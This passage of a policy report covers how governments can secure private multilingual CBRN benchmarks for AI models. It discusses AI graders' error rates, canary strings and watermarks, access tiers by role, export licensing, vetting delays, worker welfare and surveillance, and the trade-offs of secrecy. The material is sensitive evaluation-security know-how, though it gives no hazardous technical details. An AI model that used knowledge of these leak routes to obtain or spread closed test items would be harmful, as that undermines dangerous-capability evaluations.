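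AI grading has a similar record. In the joint exercise by government institutes, Vij and colleagues found that human annotators disagreed with the AI grader most often in Japanese, followed by Telugu (15.0% of responses), Mandarin (10.6%) and Farsi (8.9%). Canada's institute noticed that the grader accepted responses that encouraged something malicious as long as they contained no detailed steps. The exercise tested models that are now old, and its organisers chose the grader partly on cost, so a current model would probably do better. Answering the specific yes-or-no questions in a CBRN rubric may also be easier than making a general judgement about harm. But the Korean benchmark had rubrics like that, and CBRN and explosives was still the hardest area for the AI graders.

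These errors matter more if they are all in the same direction. If a grader is usually too lenient, as the one in the joint exercise was, grading more responses doesn't correct the bias, but human grades on a random sample make a correction possible. If people regraded 100 responses and disagreed with the machine on ten, the true rate of disagreement would probably lie between about 4% and 16%. That range is narrow enough when a model is far from the government's threshold for concern, but too wide when it is close.

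A mixed arrangement could reduce exposure more than any other method here. If the in-house model translates all 400 items and grades the responses, and one bilingual expert per language checks 100 items and their grades, ten people see 100 items each. Under the same assumption about leaks, the yearly chance of at least one leak falls from 14% to about 5%, and the expected number of leaked items falls from 60 to 5.

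The drawback is that nobody reads the other 300 translations in each language. If 2% of all the translations had serious errors, each language would have eight bad items, and the expert would find two of them on average. The government can improve on a random sample by sending the expert the items that two models translated differently and the responses on which two graders disagreed. Vij and colleagues similarly recommend that software flag borderline responses for people to review. The expert still needs to check a smaller random sample, because two models can make the same mistake.

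### Canaries and watermarks

A *canary string* is a long random code that evaluators put in every file of a benchmark. AI developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. Evaluators can also search the web for the code without revealing anything about the items.

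Canaries depend on other people's cooperation. BIG-bench, a large public benchmark from 2022, carried one, yet OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had entered the model's training data by mistake. Finding the code proves that a file got out, but the code disappears if someone copies only the questions or retypes them, so failing to find it proves very little. Like Dragos's bait, a canary usually reveals a leak after someone has read the text.

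A *watermark* gives each reader a slightly different copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to one person's account. If an item has five places where either of two wordings will do, it has 2⁵ = 32 possible versions, enough for 30 readers. Ten places give 1,024. The wording of a technical question has to be exact, so the variations should go in the instructions or other harmless text. For multiple-choice items, the order of the options can be varied instead. Four options have 24 possible orders, and two such questions together have 576. Engineers can restore the standard order before they run the test, because option order affects some models' choices.

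Two readers can remove their watermarks by comparing copies and finding the differences. Translating or paraphrasing the text also removes most watermarks, and a rubric leaked from memory doesn't carry one. Watermarks work best against people who forward a file or photograph a screen without thinking about it, and telling staff that their copies are marked may deter some of them.

A watermark can also point to an innocent person, because it identifies only the copy that leaked. An intruder may have taken that copy from the reader's computer, or the reader may have lent someone her login. Investigators also need the access logs before they accuse her.

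## Matching controls to each role, and what the controls cost

Few people on a project need every control. Mishandling Closed rubrics can do much more harm than mishandling textbook questions, and how people are likely to lose material depends on their jobs. For each job, a government can identify the most likely way material would be lost and choose the least burdensome control that prevents it.

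Several groups proposed parts of such a scheme in 2025 and 2026. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to keep high-risk multilingual tests private and to plan for extra handling rules and cleared staff. Its reporting tiers let "key vendors" see detailed methods, but reserve private test sets for developers, evaluators and national security officials who need them for a decision. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, bases access on both the tool's risk and the user's legitimacy. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sorts research at the think tank RAND into four risk groups. Depending on the group, researchers publish everything, leave out the hazardous details, share results only with people who need them, or don't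 do the work.

None of these proposals sets rules for a translator, a grader and a cloud company at each tier. The combinations of controls in the table are therefore judgements, even where a law or a leak supports an individual control.

### Controls by role and tier

"Law" means a legal duty requires the control in at least some projects. "Case" means the control responds to a documented leak or abuse, and "judgement" means it is based on reasoning alone. Limited items also need the controls for Open items, and Closed items need all three sets.

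| Role | Likeliest route of loss | Open items | Limited items | Closed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item writer | Drafts on a home computer | A second expert confirms the tier before release (case) | A supplied computer that reaches only approved services (case) | An offline computer in the supplier's office (case) |
| Translator | Pasting text into an online service, or reading it abroad | An accuracy check only (judgement) | A remote desktop with copying switched off (case); an export check (law) | Supervised work in a secure room, a few items at a time (judgement) |
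| Annotator or grader | Sharing a login, or opening files the job doesn't need | An identity check at sign-up (judgement) | Assigned items only, with an identity check at each login (case); an export check (law) | Approval by name, and a log that someone reviews (case) |
| Wet-lab subcontractor | Learning which dangerous task a proxy represents | Ordinary laboratory rules (law) | The proxy protocol without the list of pairs (judgement) | No Closed documents (judgement); a research review before risky work with an agent (law) |
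| Software or cloud supplier | Stolen keys and forgotten copies | A canary string in each file (judgement) | Short-lived keys and prompt deletion of test copies (case); no readable text for foreign administrators without any licence they need (law) | Isolated computers, or an enclave if the developer won't hand over the model (case) |

Many hazardous rubrics fall outside export law, and the government has to write any controls the law doesn't require into the contract. The cases show that a control would probably have stopped a particular leak, but not how often such leaks happen.

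The login check is there because people trade verified accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. One advertisement showed a dashboard from Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers.

For laboratory work, the government can do much of the screening before it signs a contract. NTI's *Guidance for assessing biosecurity and biosafety risks* gives research funders a few initial questions and calls for a detailed assessment only if the answer to any of them is "yes". Most proxy tasks should pass these initial questions.

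Vetting depends more on the tier than on the role. People handling Limited items need a baseline check, and those handling Closed items need a Counter Terrorist Check or an existing clearance. These levels are a matter of judgement, since the best-known contractors who leaked all held high clearances.

### A question set in Korean and Arabic

Suppose an American government institute wants 200 biology questions, with rubrics, in Korean and Arabic. The prime contractor, an American biosecurity firm, will handle the Arabic itself and subcontract the Korean to a translation agency in Seoul. Two of the firm's experts are foreign nationals. One is a Korean virologist in Seoul, and the other is a Jordanian microbiologist who works in the firm's American office on a temporary visa. Hazard review will eventually put 60 items in the Open tier, 110 in Limited and 30 in Closed.

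No source sets out a complete sequence of approvals for such a project. A workable order would be:

| Step | Decision | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which topics and languages to test | The institute's programme head |
| 2 | Whether any of the work needs classification or a CUI marking | An official with authority to decide |
| 3 | Handling terms, and whether to accept the Seoul agency | The contracting officer and the prime contractor; the agency then signs the same terms |
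| 4 | Who may write items | The institute's security officer |
| 5 | Each item's tier, and the tier of the whole set | The institute's hazard official, after the author and a second expert have given their views |
| 6 | Who may receive each item under export law | The prime contractor's export officer, with a government licence where necessary |
| 7 | Who may translate and grade each tier | The hazard official, by name for Closed items |
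| 8 | Which computers will run the model | The security officer |
| 9 | What the report may print | The programme head, after the hazard official has reviewed it |
| 10 | Which copies to keep and which to delete | The hazard official; the prime contractor and the agency confirm the deletions in writing |

An item's tier is unknown until the item is written, so the project should treat every draft as Closed until step 5. This is practical only with few writers. The official also has to assign tiers before the project chooses translators. Otherwise, the agency will already have the most hazardous items when the official identifies them.

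RAND's procedure gives an idea of the paperwork involved. The lead researcher completes one form with the proposal (under 30 minutes) and another once the project is under way (about an hour), then repeats both at the end. Completing both forms once for each of 200 items would take about 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. The institute should instead use the forms for the set as a whole and ask for only a short note on each item. It should still repeat the forms at the end, when they can cover the model's responses.

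Export law treats the two foreign experts differently. The Korean virologist can receive most unpublished rubrics on listed pathogens without a licence, because South Korea belongs to the Australia Group. No Arab country is a member, so the firm needs a licence before it shows the same rubrics to its Jordanian microbiologist. While the application is pending, the microbiologist can work on Open items and on anything outside the control list.

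Closed items can be sent to Seoul without a licence, but that doesn't make it safe to send them. The agency should get only the 170 Open and Limited items, which would take one translator between 28 and 170 hours at the pace of Scale AI's Korean project. The virologist could handle the 30 Closed items in a secure room. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that governments' AI institutes are well placed to bring together native-speaking experts and provide secure infrastructure. South Korea's institute helped build the Korean benchmark, so it could be a suitable host if the two governments agreed on terms.

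The Arabic work has no such obvious host. The joint exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes included Korean among its ten languages but not Arabic, and no Arab government took part. The Closed Arabic work would therefore have to be done in the firm's American office.

Arabic may also need more versions of each item. The Forum advises evaluators to take account of dialects and scripts, and many Arabic speakers write informally in dialect or in Latin letters. Each extra version needs more readers. The institute could test these variations with Open and Limited items and write the Closed ones only in standard Arabic, but it might then miss a weakness that appears only in dialect.

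### Scarce experts and slow checks

The largest drawback of strict rules is probably that they worsen the shortage of people who know both the science and the language. The field is small even in English. According to *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's own report, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's benchmarks and evaluations in model reports or risk frameworks.

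Each condition beyond expertise shrinks the pool of candidates. Suppose 40 native Arabic speakers have the right biology expertise. If half can read the items without a licence, 60% of those agree to vetting and 90% of those pass, about 11 remain. If only a quarter of them are free when the work arrives, the project has fewer than three people for a job that needs a translator, a reviewer and a grader. These figures are invented, but they show that a project can lose most of its candidates before background checks begin.

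The Forum recommends investing in people who have CBRN knowledge and know other languages. FedScoop reported an earlier US Department of Homeland Security proposal to train model evaluators in CBRN threats if they passed background checks or held clearances. Such training would help with the shortage, but it would also teach linguists which details matter most to an attacker. It makes the most sense for people who will read Closed items anyway.

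Security clearances also cause delays. Employees of American contractors wait an average of 197 days for a Secret clearance. In the summer of 2026, Z.ai released two versions of its GLM model 59 days apart. At that pace, it could release three more versions while an employee waited for clearance.

That comparison overstates the cost for writers and translators, because the institute can use their work on many models. Graders have to read new responses for each model, often in the short time between when the institute receives it and when it is released, so the institute should vet them before the model arrives. The American ban on building up a reserve of employees with security clearances doesn't cover lighter checks, so a supplier could keep a pool of graders who have passed those, and the institute could pay a retainer to keep them available.

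### Checking a test that nobody can see

Secrecy makes mistakes in a test harder to find. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should release each question with every model's response and score, not just the totals. The paper re-examines a public deduction test that asks which animal another animal fears. When the researchers grouped the questions by how models' scores varied, the groups largely matched the correct answers, with one group for sheep, one for wolf, and one for mouse and cat. This suggests the scores partly reflected which animals a model tended to name, not only how well it reasoned.

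A private CBRN set could have a similar flaw, which might lead a government to restrict a model or leave it alone. Outsiders could do some of the checking without seeing the questions. A government could publish a table showing which models got each numbered item right, and outsiders could look for items that strong models fail more often than weak ones, which can be a sign of a faulty answer key. An attacker would learn very little from the table if it had no topic labels. A vetted reviewer would still have to read the suspicious items to find out what was wrong.

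The paper accepts private test items, access for verified researchers, and delayed release. Delaying release protects well against contamination but poorly against misuse, because a rubric is still hazardous after it is retired.

Controls also make international comparisons harder. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes a group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States who may discuss only public information and may not share exact prompts or unpublished test content. NTI warns that differences in method can make findings about the same model look inconsistent. For example, a model's score can depend on whether the tester set its reasoning effort to "high" or "max", and reports don't always mention the setting.

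The group plans a common reporting template, which should expose differences like that. But NTI acknowledges that better reporting can't establish whether two tests measure the same thing. For private tests, someone would have to compare the questions, which the group's rules prevent. Those rules are sensible for a meeting of people from rival countries. Two allied governments could appoint one vetted reviewer to read both sets of questions, although that reviewer would then know more than almost anyone else on either project.

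Developers also keep details of their internal tests secret. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that these details help outside evaluators interpret their own results, but that sharing them creates security risks and extra work. An outside scientist may therefore be unable to examine either the government's test or the company's.

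Reports can still reveal a good deal. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard, developed with 23 experts, for reporting the results of chemical and biological benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum recommends printing one example question with hazardous details removed, such as the name of a virus. It also notes that some experts want more openness when an evaluator concludes that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability. The public has more reason to check such a claim, and the results give an attacker less to exploit, but the questions may be just as hazardous whatever the model's score.

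### Consent, support and monitoring

Evaluation work can also harm the people who do it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that some red-teamers suffer from guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. It argues that playing a malicious person is harder on people than only reading what others have written. Much of its evidence comes from content moderators, war photographers and others who deal with violence and abuse in their work. A rubric on laboratory technique is much drier than that material, so someone translating one probably faces less risk than a red-teamer who spends weeks pretending to plan an attack.

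Both should know what the work involves before they agree to it, and be able to stop without losing pay for work already done. They should also know that reading Closed items will put their names on a list of people with hazardous knowledge, which a hostile government might want.

Strict handling rules can make psychological support harder to provide. Pendse and colleagues found that contract workers often lack health benefits and that confidentiality agreements discourage people from talking about their work. They cite a study in which moderators who talked to colleagues reported less distress, while using mental health services made no significant difference. The study can't show that the conversations caused the lower distress, but it is a reason for care about splitting a set so finely that nobody has a colleague to talk to. A contract could let people who read the same items discuss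 them in the secure room, and could give them a vetted counsellor who doesn't report to their employer.

Monitoring workers also raises privacy concerns. On 27 October 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) summarizes Reuters' reporting on claims that up to 19 trackers monitor workers and that some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole work session. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) also reports noyb's claim that advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while people worked.

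Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), no regulator had found wrongdoing by 3 November. The problem may extend beyond one company. A question in France's Assemblée nationale cites a study in which all nine tools examined reportedly shared workers' identifying data with third parties.

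On a CBRN project, a video of a grader's session would be another copy of every item she opened. A log of who opened which file, and when, contains much less sensitive information and is often enough for investigators. Investigators found Reality Winner through a short list of people who had printed the document she leaked.

Vetting files need protection too. One lawsuit alleges that Mercor shared applicants' background checks with its partners (Bindley, 2026, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*). Mercor disputes the claims against it. A government can reduce this risk by keeping the vetting files itself and telling the supplier only whether each person may start work.

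### Strict or light control

The best argument for strict control is that officials can relax a rule later but can't undo the leak of a rubric. The Frontier Model Forum bases its reporting tiers on similar caution. Atanda and colleagues also favour limits on the most hazardous results, although they value open science. One expert they consulted warned that information is very difficult to control even when it is shared only with a government.

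They also cite al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, which its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started after studying Western biomedical publications. The group set up a basic laboratory, but the programme failed. The case shows that attackers read the literature. It also suggests that the literature wasn't enough, although the American invasion of Afghanistan interrupted the work as well. This supports strict control of rubrics that record practical know-how more than of questions that anyone could write from a textbook.

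Supporters of light control point out that much of the material is already public. They can also argue that secrecy leaves governments with worse evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that legal limits and information hazards often lead researchers to use harmless proxy tasks, and that much of the relevant data is classified. It links the resulting gap in evidence to great uncertainty about how much AI adds to biological and chemical risks. Public tests also let more people check models. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used the public WMDP benchmark to test models' knowledge of biological hazards.

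*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes the strongest case for openness, arguing that the benefits of checkable tests outweigh the risk of contamination. But it is about AI evaluation in general and doesn't weigh the danger that a leaked answer might help someone build a weapon.

Permanence is a reason to avoid weak tests as well as leaks. If a weak test misses a dangerous capability and the developer releases the model's weights, nobody can recall them. The model can then answer follow-up questions for everyone who downloads it, whereas a leaked rubric gives whoever finds it the answer to one question.

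Suppose strict control cuts the yearly chance of a serious leak from 14% to 5%, but weakens the test and raises the chance of missing a dangerous model from 2% to 5%. The risk of a leak falls by nine percentage points and the risk of a miss rises by three, so strict control is worthwhile only if a missed model would do less than three times as much harm as a leak. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how much secrecy weakens a CBRN test. The Forum and its critics could agree on every fact about the leaks so far and still disagree about whether strict control is worthwhile.

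Officials can at least write down the probabilities they are assuming. Atanda and colleagues warn that a risk matrix, which sorts risks into a few boxes by likelihood and severity, can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same box. The expected harm differs a hundredfold, enough to reverse a decision between strict and light controls.

The answer also varies by tier. In the Korean and Arabic project, a leak of the 60 Open items would do almost no damage, so it is a mistake to restrict them in ways that make them harder to check. The 30 Closed items justify slow and expensive handling. The 110 Limited items are the hardest to choose controls for. The institute could let verified outside researchers examine 20 of them. Any systematic fault they found would probably affect the other 90 too, and a leak would expose only those 20.
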